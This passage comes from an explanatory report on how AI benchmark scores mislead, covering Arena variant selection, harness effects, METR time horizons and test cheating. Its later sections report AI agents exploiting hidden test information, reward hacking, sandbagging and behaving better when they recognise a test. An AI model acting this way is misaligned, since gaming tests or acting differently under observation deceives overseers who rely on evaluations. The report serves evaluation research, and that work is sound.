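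The size of a standard error depends on the number of votes. After 1,000 votes between evenly matched models, the share of wins has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 11. Ignoring ties and errors in the opponents' ratings, the expected bonus from luck is:

| Votes for each variant | Standard error of the rating | Expected bonus from publishing the best of 27 |
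|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model on the leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other companies' models or versions ranked between them. As Arena replied, the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was due to chance, but a company can exploit such differences if it can hide the lower score.

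The paper's simulation of the gain is less convincing. It gives about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's simulation used 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each and found a gain of 11 points. That is close to the figure in the table and much too small to carry a weak model to the top, although it could matter between models with similar scores.

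Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the disputed simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. A benchmark is supposed to identify a variant that is truly better. If the real differences are as large as the random errors, half of the winner's apparent lead is real, just as half of a high score was in the earlier worked example. But the real half is a lead in winning Arena votes, and Llama 4 showed that what wins votes can differ from what users want.

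### Llama 4 and Arena's new rules

When Meta released Llama 4, a version called Maverick took second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had labelled this version "experimental", but many people assumed it was the model they could download. The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on Arena. AiNews' *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports that the public version ranked far below the leading models once Arena had rated it.

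Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests. It said Meta should have made clear that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison also notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to win more votes. Meta's case therefore goes beyond selecting a lucky result. The high rating may have been accurate for the model that voters saw, but Meta released a different one. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that an unnamed provider tested 27 private variants before one took second place.

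Arena denied it had favoured large companies. It said its testing rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as Arena's system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and suggested limiting each company to three variants at a time. Arena instead promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

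By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required companies using its early-release option to confirm in writing that the tested model was the one they would release. Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the released version differs from the tested one. Arena's newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. But if a company later releases a model tested this way, its score is treated as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes.

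A variant's bonus from luck disappears when it is scored only on new votes, because luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over. If Arena combines old and new votes, the bonus halves once there are as many new votes as old ones. New votes don't remove an advantage gained by training on Arena's questions or imitating the style its voters like.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Even an accurate score for the right model depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and submits its answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. The score compares the player's number of moves with the number people needed. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses.

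ARC Prize's Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and lets them carry forward only the notes they write. Its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for different levels of reasoning effort on games that ARC Prize does not publish openly.

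| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent are the best results for each harness, at different levels of effort. At maximum effort, changing only the harness changed the score by 36 points. With the other harness, the model did better without extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The better results also cost less, because the model did not have to work out each game again after every move.

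OpenAI had argued for such a change in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The score of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. OpenAI's products already worked that way, so the higher score was arguably a better guide to what customers would get. ARC Prize considers both results useful. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, and the other harness shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools.

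But comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9 percent circulated alongside 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. Under equal conditions, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still a very large improvement.

The choice of harness can even erase a ranking. On the Standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent and Astra scored about twice that. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, claims to have raised Opus 5 to 99.95 percent with its own harness. If that result holds under comparable conditions, the test no longer distinguishes two models it had separated by more than 30 points.

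TNW also recounts Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five published results after launching Astra. The reported rate of false statements went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back again. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that models and test settings are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure. Without a record of all the runs, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company corrected an error or chose a more favorable result.

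### What private test sets can fix

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train on the answers. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some tasks and checking whether models do worse on them than on the public ones. They also mention tests that generate new tasks automatically. Another precaution is a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. This works only if developers search for the string and people who copy the questions copy it too.

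Secret test questions can become less secret with use, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives the questions whenever somebody tests the model there. Even if the company never reads them, it can enter many variants of its model and keep whichever scores best, as Meta could on Arena. New questions help, but they make it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's unless the old and new tests are equally difficult.

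Hidden questions can also contain mistakes, and fewer people can find them. OpenAI's engineers could identify the faulty SWE-bench tasks because they had the descriptions, the tests and the original fixes. A private benchmark needs the same checks from reviewers who can see the questions but have no stake in the scores. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, with trained people grading the answers. It concedes that this takes far more resources than collecting problems from public code.

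## METR's time horizon

Testers keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones, so benchmark scores can't show how fast AI has improved over many years. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation, avoids this problem by measuring the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

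The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that investors study METR's chart of time horizons for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading, and that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the longest one. METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies. AI companies don't pay it, but they give it free access to their models.

### From task results to one number

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and from 66 short exercises that METR wrote itself. They cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and in the original suite they took people between one second and 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

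1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.
2. METR gives the model the same instructions and runs it six times on each task, after adjusting the harness on a separate set of tasks.
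3. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. Language models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S-shape from near 100 percent on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

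P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(H / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β is the slope, which shows how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. H and β are the values that best fit all the successes and failures.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures give the slope, β. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41. Each time a task doubles in length, the odds of success fall by a third.

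| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Because the curve is so shallow, a small error in its slope changes the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.5 had the same 80 percent horizon but a slope of 0.35, its 50 percent horizon would be seven hours instead of just under five.

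### What a time horizon means

METR uses the time horizon as an indicator of autonomous capability, meaning how difficult a task a model can complete without human help. It does not measure how long a model can work by itself, although people often read it that way. AI agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. METR's long tasks are supposed to be single pieces of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

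A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of about the same length as its time horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help with only some of its failures.

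The human times are for people new to a project, such as freelancers or recent hires, and someone who knows the code well could often finish sooner. The horizon also applies only to the kinds of task in the suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and graphical computer use, often with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential growth there but very different horizons, and expects the horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

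Many readers took METR's original study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that the study provides little evidence on that question and, if anything, counts against the most aggressive forecasts.

### The trend and its corrections

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It added that growth might have sped up in 2024.

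METR (2026) replaced the original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added long tasks and changed or removed others that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. On the new suite, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a roughly 17-fold increase each year, although METR cautioned that the trend is sensitive to the mix of tasks. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite and 320 minutes on the new one.

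In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. At a doubling time of four months, a 20 percent drop is less than six weeks of progress, so the correction matters much more for comparing two similar models than for the long-term trend.

### Why a few long tasks decide the result

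To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 percent, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, but the best models now fail too few of the tasks in its suite. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite, but METR has measured human times for only five of the 31. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report by The Decoder, states that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

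An invented example shows how much the horizon depends on these tasks. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of two-hour tasks, and the suite has only ten longer tasks, each taking people 16 hours. A logistic curve through the success rates at two hours and 16 hours gives the following horizons.

| 16-hour tasks completed | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 10 hours |
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
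| 6 of 10 | 38 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 420 hours |

One more success can add a few hours to the time horizon, or several hundred. As the model's success rate on long tasks approaches its rate on short ones, the curve becomes almost flat and crosses 50 percent far beyond the longest task in the suite. Running the model more often on the same ten tasks would help only a little, because the result would still depend on which ten tasks METR chose.

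The actual estimates are similarly uncertain. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artifact. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated" a month after METR introduced it. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Since May 2026 METR has warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

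### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite, and the result depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on its ReAct harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

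| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | METR gave none |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap represents about 18 months of progress.

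Each way of handling the cheating runs can mislead. Counting them all as failures may make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out would be fair only if the model cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why that interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

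METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. The estimate of more than 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts the suite, and even the 11.3-hour estimate depends on METR having found the cheating and judged it correctly. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have produced different estimates.

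METR still had to judge how capable the model was. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based its judgement of the model's capability on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI, the company whose model it was evaluating. The time horizon therefore contributed little to the kind of decision it is meant to inform.

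OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these teams would check only for confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

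### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care METR had put into its tasks but called the premise flawed, because it uses the time people need for a task to measure how difficult the task is for an AI. In METR's data, the average time for writing one payment-processing program is 23 hours 37 minutes, and the task's specification is 3,000 words long. A person may need hours just to read and type, which take a language model very little time.

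*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested METR's assumption that task difficulty has a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of human time. It fitted a flexible curve instead, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take humans 25 minutes are therefore hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 3 minutes, and going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

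The time a task takes humans is a reasonable guide to its difficulty across most of the range, but equal distances on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress. Between GPT-4 and o1, the best models crossed a stretch where tasks take humans longer but aren't much harder, so the chart probably overstates the improvement between those two models relative to the improvement that followed.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human timings come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR says it hires skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This addresses doubts about their competence, but not about whether they are typical. If they are faster than average, the horizons are biased downwards, but their unfamiliarity with the projects biases the horizons upwards. METR thinks its times probably overestimate how long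 an expert would need.

If every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. The trend would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks. That is possible, since METR has timed people on few of the long tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

### Messy work and the 50 percent bar

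Witkin also thinks the tasks are too unlike real work, citing METR's own list of differences. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The tasks don't involve cooperating or competing with others, few require economical use of a limited resource, and a single mistake has severe consequences in very few of them. METR accepts this criticism. In its original study, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work they scored substantially lower when METR judged their results as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

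OpenAI's internal data allow a rough comparison with real work. The company's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those taking four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 percent. A logistic curve through the two October success rates, each placed at the middle of its time range, crosses 50 percent success at about 2.2 hours and 80 percent at about 16 minutes.

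In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam also estimates a time horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80 percent success, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. He finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's data using a general index of benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

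Part of this gap comes from differences in how people measured task length. Naam acknowledges that someone who knows a project well may finish up to ten times as fast as the newcomers whom METR times. A tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. The extrapolated horizons are also not METR measurements. Naam's criticism therefore applies more to people who use METR's chart to predict how much work AI can take over than to the chart itself.

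The 50 percent bar is also controversial. Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a measure that allows failure half the time gives no information about reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. The choice of bar can change how models compare. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 percent, but at 80 percent it was about level with older models.

METR replies that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates and that it expects the same at higher success rates. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more very short tasks, and a single faulty task could distort the result. The tasks would have to be short because, if the curve for Opus 4.5 held that far from its midpoint, the model's 95 percent horizon would be about two minutes and its 99 percent horizon about seven seconds.

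Marcus is right, however, that the suite can still measure 80 percent horizons. Naam puts Mythos Preview's at about four hours, well within the range METR considers reliable. For the newest models, the 80 percent horizon is a safer basis for comparison than a 50 percent horizon near the limit of what the suite can measure. The required success rate should also depend on how the model is used. A 50 percent rate may be enough when a person can check the result quickly, but not when a mistake would do serious damage or be hard to notice.

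### Longer tasks and other measures

METR had already tested AI agents on much longer tasks with MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. In early results reported in April 2026, agents completed some tasks that would take people weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program. On 20 November, METR updated the time horizon itself in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

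The new suite has tasks that take people far longer than the old ones did. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The new suite is harder for models, but its scale is less certain because most of its human completion times are estimates. If the estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, a measured horizon of one working week would really be two and a half days.

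METR also added a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In another task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people. METR has too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast models are improving at them.

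METR has also proposed a metric based on money instead of human time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. METR tried the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each one-percent gain in speed.

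Six AI models then tried to improve the contest's already highly optimised program, at up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1 percent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. Because the method measures how much a program improves, it doesn't need tasks that the best models fail. But the cost of human work is very uncertain, and METR has tried the method on only this project.

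## AI systems that recognise or cheat tests

For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could recognise an emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused the company in September 2015. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

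A laboratory emissions test is easy to recognise because the car stands on rollers and the driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. In a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and measured their emissions on ordinary roads. One car covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, and two were also tested in the California regulator's laboratory, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*.

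Two of the three cars were Volkswagens. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. The engineers could find this without knowing about the software because they measured the cars in conditions that it classed as normal driving. Their results did not reveal the cause, but they led the EPA and California's regulator to investigate. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* says that investigation uncovered the software.

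### Three ways a model can distort a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose. An AI model can acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Effect on the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Takes a forbidden or unintended shortcut to a high score | Capability looks too high |
| Behaving better under test | Recognises the test and breaks fewer rules than it otherwise would | The model looks too safe |
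| Sandbagging | Deliberately does worse than it could | Capability looks too low |

Volkswagen's cars did the second of these. Undetected cheating adds a positive gaming term to a capability score, and sandbagging adds a negative one.

### CheatBench

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents cheat when given an opportunity. The benchmark, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, covers ten kinds of work, including mathematics, programming and creative writing. In one task, an agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but the image file contains a pointer to the correct coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the coordinates, but not if it only notices the pointer.

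Overall rates for the nine agents ranged from 11 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gave the same figures in October. One of the ten categories measures how far an agent shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion, so the overall rate is not quite a percentage of runs.

The paper also reports three different averages for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3: 39 percent as the main figure, 41.6 percent without the forecasting category, and 36.7 percent in a comparison that used chess as the only board game. Comparisons between CheatBench results therefore depend on which categories they include.

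Phan and colleagues mostly relied on context, such as a job interview, to make clear that they expected honest work. They then tested the effect of adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions.

| Agent | Original instructions | With "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% |

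CheatBench probably overstates how often agents cheat in everyday use, because honest work can never pass several of its tasks. For example, the checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the correct number of pieces, and the checker for a writing task accepts only a near-copy of a rival's text. The cheating rates measure what agents do after honest attempts keep failing.

Small changes in a test's wording can also affect how often agents cheat. In a separate chess test, agents could secretly consult a chess program. The original instructions described the test as a measure of their ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do without help. When Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to refer to playing against "other players", the share of games in which GPT-6 Astra cheated fell from 90 to 15 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1's share fell from 30 percent to zero.

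### The Dreadnode audit

Models also cheat on tests that were not designed to provoke cheating. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode audited 22 models on 23 puzzles from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark in which a model must exploit a weakness in a practice system to find a hidden string. They ran each model once on every puzzle under each of three sets of instructions, always with internet access.

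A language model read the record of every run, and a program searched for signs of cheating that the model might have missed. The language model then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person resolved the disagreements that remained. One of the tested models barely attempted the puzzles under the middle set of instructions, so the audit excluded those runs.

| Instructions about cheating | Passes | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks solved without cheating |
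|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Solve it legitimately | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| List of banned actions and a threat of automatic failure | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

The 37.1 percent figure comes from runs in which the instructions forbade nothing. Almost all the cheating in those runs involved searching the web for published solutions, which many users would welcome in ordinary work. Copying a solution inflates a capability score whether or not the rules allow it, but copying when no rule forbids it is weak evidence that a model is dishonest. The runs with explicit rules are better evidence about honesty, and even under the strictest instructions, eight models passed some puzzles by cheating.

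A cheated pass also doesn't prove that the model lacked the skill. When Claude Opus 4.8 wasn't told to work legitimately, it passed 19 puzzles, but only 8 cleanly. When told to, it passed 20, all cleanly. Chance could explain a difference of about four puzzles between runs, but not the increase of twelve in clean passes. Counting the cheated passes as failures would have understated the model's ability by more than half. METR had the same difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it got three different time horizons depending on how it treated cheating.

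Kouremetis and colleagues found no sign in the companies' published reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI had audited their cybersecurity results for cheating. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored near 100 percent on Cybench, and had called the benchmark saturated.

### Why the measures disagree

Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports reward hacking rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent across 25 scenarios. The table compares these rates with results from CheatBench and with the share of tasks on which models tried to cheat in the Dreadnode audit.

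| Developer | Dreadnode, no instructions | Dreadnode, strictest instructions | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44.2% | 6.5% | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 33.3% | 8.7% | 47% (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| xAI | 37.0% | 23.9% | 78% (Grok 4.7) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Google | 21.7% | 6.5% | 75% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

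Anthropic has the worst result in the first column and one of the best in the last two, partly because Dreadnode tested older models. A developer's models can also differ widely. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 percent on CheatBench and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11. The CheatBench and Gray Swan results are more consistent for the models that both tested, with Opus 5.5 far below Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in each.

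Differences in instructions explain much of the remaining variation in cheating rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured attempted cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where the instructions state what is off limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. In the Dreadnode audit, the same model tried to cheat on 56.5 percent of tasks without instructions, 30.4 percent when told to work legitimately and 8.7 percent under the strictest rules. AISI's figure falls within that range, although its tasks were different.

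Estimates of cheating also vary because researchers count different things. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman reported on earlier work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found cheating in about 0.3 percent of Cybench logs. An audit by Dreadnode found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Dreadnode's figure is higher partly because it includes any search for a solution, even one that found nothing useful.

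Tests also differ in the opportunities they give models to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, but no internet access. The newest Claude models never took the shortcuts, and the highest rate for any model was 13.9 percent. A model that looks up answers whenever it can might not tamper with tests, so no single cheating rate describes a model in all situations.

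It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI and Dreadnode found no consistent relationship. On matched CheatBench tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often than newer models, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the evidence as mixed.

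### Cheating rates as targets

Public rankings give developers a reason to lower their models' cheating rates. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that he hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Companies can rank well by training models that cheat less, but there are also easier ways to rank well.

CheatBench runs agents in their developers' own harnesses. A company could add a line like "Don't cheat!" to its harness and get a much lower cheating rate without changing the model. Only customers who use that harness would benefit. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of cases in Meta's harness and 96.6 percent in a general one, though this doesn't show that Meta designed its harness with the benchmark in mind.

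A developer could also train a model to avoid the kinds of files that CheatBench plants, since the benchmark is public. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had prepared. They also cite a training run that Anthropic had to roll back after agents learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

None of this is evidence that a company has gamed either ranking. Gray Swan has its own conflict of interest because it also does private evaluations for AI companies. It says it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and publishes its policy on such conflicts.

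### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used. It matters most for tests of how a model behaves, as the following invented example shows. Suppose a model breaks rules in 20 percent of situations that it takes to be real and in 2 percent of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the measured rate is:

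measured rate = a × 2% + (1 − a) × 20%

| Share of tests recognised | Measured rate of rule-breaking | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.6% | 20% |
| 20.6% | 16.3% | 20% |
| 60% | 9.2% | 20% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 20% |

A model that became better at recognising tests would look safer even if its behaviour in real use stayed the same. The first two shares in the table are real. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in one of OpenAI's training runs. The rates of rule-breaking are invented, so the table doesn't show how much that rise affected any safety result.

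In other work published in 2025, the two organisations found causal evidence that models secretly break rules less often when they are aware of being tested. In CheatBench, however, agents that voiced suspicion that their honesty was being tested cheated in 74.6 percent of runs, compared with 62.3 percent for the others. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of awareness, because agents often become suspicious as a result of finding the planted clue, and those that never find it have less opportunity to cheat.

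*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found evaluation awareness in several Chinese models and gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60 percent. Neo Research also found that models changed their behaviour when they recognised a test. Kimi K2.6's score and the 20.6 percent from OpenAI's training run come from different tests, so we cannot use them to tell which model is more aware of being tested.

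### Detecting awareness and the limits of stated reasoning

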